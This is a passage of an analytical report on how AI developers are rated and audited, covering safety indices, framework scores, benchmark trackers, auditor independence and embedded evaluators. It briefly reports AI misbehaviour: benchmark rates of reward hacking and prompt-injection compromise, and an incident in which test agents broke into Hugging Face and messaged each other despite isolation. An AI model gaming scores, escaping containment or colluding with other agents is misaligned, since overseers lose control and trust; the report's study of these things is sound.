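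People could not learn about AI developers as quickly as they learn about marketplace sellers. With the invented numbers above, a rater who produced two independent reports a year on a developer would need more than eight years to produce 17, and the company's leaders and policies would be unlikely to stay the same for that long. More raters would not help much if they all worked from the company's own publications, but better evidence in each report would help. One check could be enough if a false claim would almost certainly fail it and a true one would almost certainly pass.

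For public ratings, the AI market has two advantages over eBay. A leading developer can hardly escape a bad record by returning under a new name, and there are few enough companies for a rater to examine each one closely, which nobody could do for 141,138 sellers.

Card collectors turned to professional grading to judge quality that buyers' ratings missed. Sellers had paid for grading of two-thirds of the cards that Jin and Kato watched, and the winners of those auctions tended to be more experienced buyers. The grader held the card, used a published scale, and charged a fee that did not depend on the grade. Most ratings of AI developers are based on public documents, which is more like grading a card from the seller's photograph and description. An equally close examination of a developer would require access to unreleased models, test records and staff. The grade would also not last as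 long, because a developer can release a new model or rewrite its safety policy within months, while a sealed card stays as it was.

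## Existing ratings of AI developers: what they measure and what they verify

As of 2026, ratings of AI developers differ in how much they add to the companies' own documents. The best known is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute is trying to give AI developers a public reputation to protect, as eBay's ratings did for its sellers.

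### From 37 indicators to one letter

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. To choose them, staff at the Future of Life Institute started from a public ranking of model quality on 11 April and made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. They then collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June. Most of it came from the companies' own reports and policies, and some from news stories, court cases and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets showing what each company had done on each indicator.

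Seven outside experts read the sheets, among them the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each expert graded only the domains close to their own field, and gave each company one letter per domain. The sheets described what each grade should mean in absolute terms, but the experts decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute turned the letters into numbers on the American college scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains. This is how the two leading companies did:

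| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published policies on dangerous abilities | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling systems as capable as humans or more so | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) |
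| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and whistleblowing | B (3.0) | C (2.0) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, lobbying | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) |
| Average of the letters | | | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| Published score | | | 2.66 | 2.28 |

Google DeepMind came third with 2.01, followed by Meta (1.32) and the Chinese developers Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) received failing scores.

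### What the letters and averages hide

The last two rows of the table do not match. The score calculated from the published letters is lower than the institute's for all nine companies, with gaps ranging from 0.06 for Google DeepMind to 0.31 for Z.ai. This is probably because the institute averages the experts' original grades and then rounds down, so a company gets a letter only if its average reaches that letter's value. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of a B- and appears as a C+.

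Because scores are rounded down to letter grades, a small change can look large. OpenAI's score from the Future of Life Institute fell from 2.31 in the December 2025 edition to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. One expert could have caused the drop. For example, if four people graded current harms and one of them gave OpenAI a C instead of a B-, the domain average would fall by 0.175 and the overall score by 0.03. The panel had also gained a member since December, and the current harms domain had two new indicators, so the drop may have had nothing to do with OpenAI's conduct.

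Letter grades can also hide large differences. OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a C although their scores are 0.27 apart. The institute reports that OpenAI has taken the lead in risk assessment, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ there. By letter grade alone, Alibaba Cloud would rank above Z.ai. News coverage can distort the ratings further. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated report, swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

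Averaging the domains equally is a judgement about what matters. Under that average, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information makes up for its D+ on plans to control far more capable systems. If existential safety counted for half of the total and the other domains shared the rest, Anthropic's score from the letters would drop from 2.55 to 2.05, OpenAI's would be 1.78 and Google DeepMind's 1.57. The three would stay in the same order, but a reader who cares mainly about catastrophe would think worse of all of them.

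The institute keeps the individual grades confidential. That may let experts grade more frankly, but outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed. A B- could come from four people who all gave a B-, or from two who gave an A- and two who gave a C-, in which case it would match nobody's opinion. The published comments show at least some disagreement. Some experts found almost nothing to evaluate on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents.

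The most serious limit, which the institute itself states, is that it cannot independently check companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". The risk assessment domain is meant to cover tests that companies ran, rather than tests they promised, but the evidence that they ran them is largely their own account. A company that convincingly described tests it never ran would get the same grade as one that ran them. The institute could not grade some important practices, such as what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this information.

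The current harms domain is the main exception. Its evidence includes scores on safety benchmarks from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, as well as news reports and lawsuits over deployed products. xAI failed this domain partly because of outside reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexualised images of minors. However, one expert thought passing the benchmarks showed no more than "basic functionality", and several noted that companies with good scores had also been linked to serious harm.

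### Ratings of what companies publish

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks, and in far more detail. Its staff scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Each criterion's weight is a percentage of the broader category it belongs to. In Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet that uses SaferAI's headings, identifying risks counts for 25% of the total score, classifying known risks counts for 40% of the identification score, and covering the risks described in the literature counts for 50% of the classification score. This last criterion is therefore worth 5 points out of 100. Anthropic got 50% on it, or 2.5 points.

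Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 51%. Two weaknesses were most common. No company scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero for having a process to discover dangers not already listed.

For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, SaferAI publishes a score, a quotation from the company's framework, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that thinks a score is unfair can point to the sentence it believes SaferAI misread. This isn't possible with the AI Safety Index, because its experts don't publish how they weighed the evidence.

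These scores are precise, but they cover a narrow subject. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may not do what its framework promises, and that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Press coverage can obscure these limits. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that a score of 100% meant a company had implemented measures in exemplary fashion, which a reader could easily take to mean that someone had checked the implementation.

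SaferAI's scores bear indirectly on honesty. Stelling and colleagues found that phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. California now fines companies up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation, and vague wording makes that harder to settle. SaferAI has continued the work, and the Future of Life Institute lists a July 2026 update to its ranking.

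Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies and 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. However, the team had also changed the indicators, raised the standard for several of them, and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Without scores for the same companies on the same questions, one cannot tell how much of the 18-point fall came from companies publishing less. A transparency index can also reward a company for disclosing information that no one has tested for accuracy.

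A rating based on companies' promises is closer to the subject of this report. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments on outside testing, protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and research on risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim, and scored the 16 companies that had signed. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described.

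OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so those zeros do not show 11 broken promises. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. Some of the signatories largely don't develop models and had few weights to protect. A company could also get a point for a practice that it described and never carried out. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, and acknowledge that "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish".

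They blame the design of the commitments. The White House set up no way to monitor them, and much of the wording was too vague to tell what would count as compliance. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show compliance, and that companies report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what they did and whether they changed anything because of the commitments.

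### Ratings that test the models, and a tracker of claims

Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Unlike the raters above, it runs its own tests, using 17 benchmarks. Most public data on model safety comes from the models' developers, as iAfrica notes in a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

One benchmark covers reward hacking, which is when a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least often, in 0.8% of attempts across 25 scenarios. Two Anthropic models did it in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another benchmark covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model is working on. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result and was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time,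 compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

These numbers would be very useful for checking a developer's claims about a released model. If a company announced that its model almost never cheats and Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 50%, someone would have to explain the difference. But they can't be used to check whether the company ran the pre-release tests it described, or what it will do with a more dangerous model later. The results also differ so much between models and hazards that a single grade for "Google" would mean very little.

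Two projects by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman looked more closely at the claims themselves. AI Lab Watch assessed what companies were doing to avert catastrophes, and the Future of Life Institute still uses its record of their safety research. AISafetyClaims.org tracked what companies claimed about the safety of their models. According to the institute, Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025 and AISafetyClaims.org on 1 September 2025, so neither covers the past year. Coverage is also limited in the rest of this small field, but this gap matters more because hardly anyone else was examining claims one by one.

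| Rating | Documents | Conduct | Model behaviour | Truth of statements | What the rater checked itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Yes | Partly, through news reports and a survey | Yes, through other groups' benchmarks | Only in some comments | None of the companies' claims |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No | The wording of each framework |
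| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Yes | Only disclosure | No | No | What companies had disclosed |
| White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | As the companies describe it | No | Partly, by looking for evidence that promises were kept | Whether that evidence was public |
| AI Lab Watch | Yes | Partly, through published research | No | No | Which safety research companies had published |
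| Frontier Hazard Tracker (iAfrica) | No | No | Yes | No | How models behave on 17 benchmarks |

Existing ratings measure very little about companies' honesty. On a generous count, three of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators compare what a company says with what it does: whether its whistleblowing record matches its policy, whether it has kept to the commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and whether its lobbying matches its public positions.

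The written findings are more useful than the grades for judging companies' honesty, because they identify broken or misleading statements. The experts found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The experts were harshest about Meta, which they said had enforced an agreement that stopped someone criticising the company.

None of the ratings in the table takes a specific dated claim, tests it against evidence that the company does not control, and publishes a verdict. Wang and colleagues start from companies' promises but rely on the companies for evidence, while Gray Swan gathers its own evidence but does not start from promises. Combining the two approaches would be a good way to check claims about released models without needing any company's permission. Checking claims about internal practices would still require someone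 inside the company.

### Do the raters agree?

If two competent raters examined the same company and reached opposite conclusions, at least one of the ratings would be a poor basis for punishing it. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings can be compared for five companies. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported on new editions of both on 17 July 2025. Both had Anthropic first and OpenAI second. For the full order, the index's December 2025 scores can stand beside SaferAI's from July:

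| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Rank | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 1 | 2.67 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.31 | 2 |
| Meta | 22% | 3 | 1.10 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 2.08 | 3 |
| xAI | 18% | 5 | 1.17 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The calculation squares the difference between each company's two ranks and adds up the results, which here gives 0 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. For n companies, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (that sum)/(n(n² − 1)). For these five companies, it is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70.

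That correlation is based on only five companies. If the index's order were random, it would agree with SaferAI's at least this well about 12% of the time. Nearly all the agreement comes from the top two companies. Among the other three, Meta ranks first in SaferAI's ratings and last in the index. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in rank. Meta overtook xAI in the July 2026 index, and using that order raises the correlation to 0.90.

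Some of the disagreement over Meta comes from what each rater looked at. SaferAI assessed Meta's framework, and on the 2025 sheet Meta had the best score of the five for identifying risks, 33% against Anthropic's 28%. The index also counts harms, whistleblowing and lobbying, where Meta has done much worse. A company can have a decent policy and a poor record, so both ratings may be right about Meta. But readers deciding whether to trust the company will get different answers depending on which rating they read.

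The two ratings are also not independent. The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, though the institute's own experts do the grading. The link may have been closer in July 2025, since the institute's sheet that year included percentage scores that look like SaferAI's. The two organizations read many of the same documents and partly use the same checklist, so even perfect agreement between them would have been weak evidence that either was right.

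A company's score is even less informative than its rank. An earlier assessment of companies' safety policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Anthropic 82%, Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. Google DeepMind lost points because it had not yet published a safety framework. After it published one, SaferAI gave it only 20%, using a much harder test that compared the company with nuclear power and aviation. Companies can therefore quote whichever score looks best, and a customer who sees a single percentage can't tell whether it is good.

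### Do the grades predict conduct?

Even if raters agreed, they could all be wrong. The more useful test is whether companies with better grades go on to behave better, and an awkward case for the AI Safety Index arose almost immediately.

The institute released the index on 7 July 2026, with OpenAI in the lead on risk assessment. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

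The grade still has some value. The risk assessment domain covers how thoroughly a company tests its models, and the experts put OpenAI ahead because of its broad range of tests and its varied outside testers. They were not grading how well it contained its agents during a test. A company that runs more hacking tests also has more chances for one to go wrong, so broader testing could come with more accidents of this kind even if it makes the company safer overall.

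The indicator closest to what went wrong is in another domain, existential safety, where OpenAI had a D+. It covers whether companies have technical controls to detect and prevent misbehaviour by models they use internally. The experts also criticised OpenAI because outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Late testing is a different problem from agents escaping a test, but both come from neglecting what models might do inside the company. The index's comments therefore gave a better warning than its headline about risk assessment, and even that headline did not mean the leader was free of problems, since its grade was a C+.

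A sound rating also would not guarantee that the top-rated company never has an accident. Suppose OpenAI had a 10% chance of a serious incident in the following six months if the index is informative, and a 20% chance if it is worthless. Someone who began with even odds should then, after the break-in, think there is a 67% chance that the index is worthless. That is a substantial shift from 50%, but a single case cannot justify a much larger one. The result also depends on probabilities that nobody knows, and the conduct of the eight other companies over the same period is evidence too.

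Gray Swan's results, from five months after the index, give a second rough check on it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best grades, took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking, and xAI, which had failed, did badly. Google DeepMind, third in the index, fits less well. One of its models had a much higher rate of reward hacking than the top two companies' models, while others had the best results on prompt injection. Even where the results match the index, they are weak evidence that it predicts behaviour, because it had already drawn on benchmarks of model behaviour. Companies whose models did well in winter may simply have done well again in spring, which could have been predicted without grading their governance.

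A proper test of the grades would begin with a list of outcomes, fixed before anyone sees the grades. It could include broken commitments, missed deadlines for promised reports, corrections to published test results, and serious incidents. People who did not know the grades would then decide which of these had happened. They would have to adjust for exposure, since a company that runs a million agents has more chances of an accident than one that runs a thousand. Disclosure is harder to adjust for, because a company that reports its own failures will look worse than one that hides them, and companies with good grades for sharing information probably report more.

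To show that the seven experts' work adds something to a count of broken promises, the grades would also have to predict better than a simple rule, such as assuming that each company will break about as many promises as it did last year.

The greatest obstacle is the small number of companies. Suppose well-graded companies break an important promise in 10% of half-year periods and badly graded ones in 30%. A researcher would need about 60 half-years of data on each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With nine companies and two editions a year, collecting that data would take nearly seven years. It would probably take longer, because a company's conduct in one period is not independent of its conduct in the next.

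Counting individual promises would be faster. If each of the nine companies made 15 checkable promises a year, there would be 135 to follow in the first year, although promises by the same company would tend to have similar outcomes. The promises would have to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether the company had kept them, and Stelling and colleagues found that many are not.

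## What makes a rater credible: money, selection and access

It may take years to learn whether AI developers with better grades behave better, so for now readers have to judge the raters by how they work. A credible rater is independent, meaning it can report bad news without suffering for it. It is competent enough to tell a good test from a bad one, and it has access to the evidence behind a claim. It also has a reputation of its own, meaning people remember its mistakes and trust it less because of them.

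A rater can have some of expertise, access, independence and public trust without having all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has great technical expertise. But when OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards of its model GPT-5.5, the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A company's own safety staff have plenty of access but depend on the company for their salaries. A newspaper can be independent and widely trusted but unable to judge a technical claim about a model.

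The same rater can also be more credible in one job than in another. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it use a "railfree" version and read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. In October it agreed terms with Anthropic under which the company cannot veto its findings. METR was no more competent in October than in June, but readers have more reason to believe a favourable report written under the October terms.

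### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories that had to submit outside audits of their pollution to the state regulator. Normally, each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect the factory to hire someone else next time.

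For about half of the factories, picked at random, the team changed the system. It assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. It also sent engineers to some of the factories, without warning the auditors, to repeat their readings. In the second year, it paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

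Because the team chose the factories at random, the reform almost certainly caused these changes. But the reform had several parts, introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Taking the choice of auditor away from the factory may have mattered most, or auditors may have become honest mainly because someone was checking their work.

Two features of the Gujarat case are missing for most claims about AI. The factories cleaned up because the reports went to a regulator that could shut them down, whereas a developer with a poor report may face no such regulator. Engineers can also check a reading by measuring the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer, so a second evaluator's disagreement would not prove the first one wrong. For simpler claims, such as whether staff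 ran a certain test before a release, repeat checks could work as well as they did in Gujarat.

### Paying for a rating, and shopping for one

Credit ratings show a subtler effect of money. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

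While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The increase may have corrected ratings that were too strict, but it occurred only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the borrower, because the expected fees were larger or the bonds were of lower quality. S&P's valuable reputation did not prevent the change.

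A company that chooses its rater can end up with an inflated rating even if every rater is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modeled this in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, where a seller can get several ratings and publish only the best one. Ratings of a simple asset will be close together, so the seller gains little from shopping, but ratings differ more when the asset is complex, and the published one will then tend to be too high.

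Suppose a company deserves 60 out of 100, and each rater's score is right on average but has a standard deviation of 10. If the company gets two scores and publishes the better one, the published score will average about 66. If it gets four and publishes the best, the average rises to about 70. With a standard deviation of only 2, the best of four would average about 62. More raters therefore inflate the published score further if the company controls which results come out.

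AI developers are hard to rate, and raters already disagree about some of them, as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI did about Meta. A developer can also limit scrutiny by choosing an evaluator, even a strict one, that will accept a narrow question, a short visit or a developer veto over the report.

Skreta and Veldkamp considered having investors commission the ratings instead. That reduces the bias but may leave nobody willing to pay, because everyone can use a public rating for free. The problem is probably worse for AI safety, where most of the people at risk aren't investors or customers and have no easy way to pool their money.

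Rated companies can still pay for the work if they don't control who does it or whether the rater gets paid. In the United States, fees from national banks fund most of the budget of the agency that supervises them, but a bank can't choose its examiner or refuse to pay because it disliked the last report.

### How much a rater would need to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. They want auditors to verify companies' safety claims using non-public information and to examine the whole company, since a model can do harm before it goes on sale.

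At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak only about a particular system. They recommend this level for all leading developers. At level 2, the auditor needs more access to non-public information, takes less on trust and covers risks across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. Auditors at levels 3 and 4 would take still less on trust, and a level 4 audit could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. Nobody can carry out a level 3 or 4 audit yet.

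Auditors need more access to provide higher levels of assurance. This can include access to the inside of the model, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Each kind of access removes a way for the company to mislead the auditor. For example, an auditor who can only query a finished model cannot tell whether staff trained it to do well on the test, but training records or interviews might reveal this.

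Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait out a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer. They want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that inspects the firms auditing American listed companies. Such oversight resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat. They think developers should be able to correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

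Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. The proposals may still be sound, and the levels would make it easier to notice when an auditor overstates its work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Since then the two companies have reached quite different arrangements.

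Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic laptops and desks and can see about as much as the company's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR keeps the team separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

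OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three days earlier, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* had set out the terms of one of them in unusual detail, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms of the others. The main differences are these:

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
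|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with narrow redactions that Anthropic can require |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
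| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts, over six weeks | Its own report, minus OpenAI's redactions and anything about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inside of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It will set its own priorities, but only within the access OpenAI agrees to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that this work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

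Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but thinks it has plainly fallen short of Altman's pledge. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not cleared approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

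The rule on conversations should worry some critics more than it does, because it changes what staff will say. Apollo can use something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, since employees can be wrong or speak loosely. But a company will seldom want to confirm that it skipped a test. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

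Raters also have little time. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit got two days at OpenAI and later four more. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones reasonably treats this as a sign that the study was incomplete, though it has a conflict of interest of its own, which it discloses: its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Six staff with desks at Anthropic should be able to do much better.

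### Who picks the evaluators, and who pays

In every arrangement so far, the company has chosen its evaluators. Transluce has to submit the names of its staff to OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets, but it could also keep out a known critic.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers vary. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt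 AI, so it benefits if they trust the technology.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires, among other things, that evaluators be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better than paying evaluators itself. The company also compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

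The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September, has not changed this. The signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the Associated Press reported at the time that the accord was voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. If OpenAI can meet its commitment with assessors it picked, on terms it negotiated with each of them, the accord still lets developers choose their own auditors, as companies in Gujarat did before the experiment.

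State legislators have proposed firmer rules. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require annual third-party audits. This would stop a company from skipping a bad year, but audits were also mandatory for Gujarat's factories, and most violations there went unreported. California's SB 813, as introduced that year, proposed to let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and to give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. If developers could choose among several approved bodies, the most lenient would have an advantage. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would help build the record that auditors currently lack.

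### An activist, a contractor and a leak

Each of the following raters has an obvious problem with its credibility, and the problems affect different parts of the result.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute's index includes endorsing that statement as an indicator, so a company loses credit for disagreeing with the institute. The institute chooses the indicators, although outside experts award the grades.

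The effect of this one indicator is small. If the experts weighted the indicators in each domain equally, changing a company's mark on one of them from an F to an A would raise its overall score by 0.07 to 0.17, depending on the domain, which is less than half of Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI in July 2026. If no company endorses the statement, the indicator lowers every score without changing the order. As a campaigner for stricter rules, the institute benefits if all companies look bad, so its ranking is more trustworthy than the level of its grades. The ranking is less reliable where an indicator rewards support for laws that the institute favours.

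The institute also takes much of its evidence from the companies. In the questionnaire for the 2025 edition, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested its models before release, but OpenAI decided what those testers could see.

Gray Swan, which runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, says it funds its public tests itself, but it has other ties to AI companies. It builds benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and was still chairing the board's Safety and Security Committee in late 2025. Transluce will send its unredacted findings about OpenAI to that committee, so raters in this small field can be connected to each other as well as to the companies they rate.

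Such ties could distort the ranking because they give Gray Swan a reason to favour some developers. The published results are mixed, with OpenAI first on reward hacking but Nvidia doing very badly on prompt injection. Self-funding protects only the test budget, so a company can still lose a partner's business over the results. Outsiders could check for favouritism by rerunning a sample of the tests, but publishing all of them would let developers train their models to pass them.

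The third case involves confidential security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Reuters could not verify this. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that the rating suggests a company can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states.

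In their replies, as given by ProtoThema, neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic said that countering state-backed threats needed more investment and was a matter for government as well as industry. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes how Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that it was vulnerable to state hackers.

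These assessments covered how companies protect their models, which public raters know almost nothing about because companies rarely disclose it. The assessors may have had better evidence, but there was no public report, and the public learned their verdict only through two anonymous sources. Keeping the details secret makes sense because they would help thieves. The assessed security level would help thieves much less, and a company could publish it each year with the assessor's name.

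### What confidentiality costs

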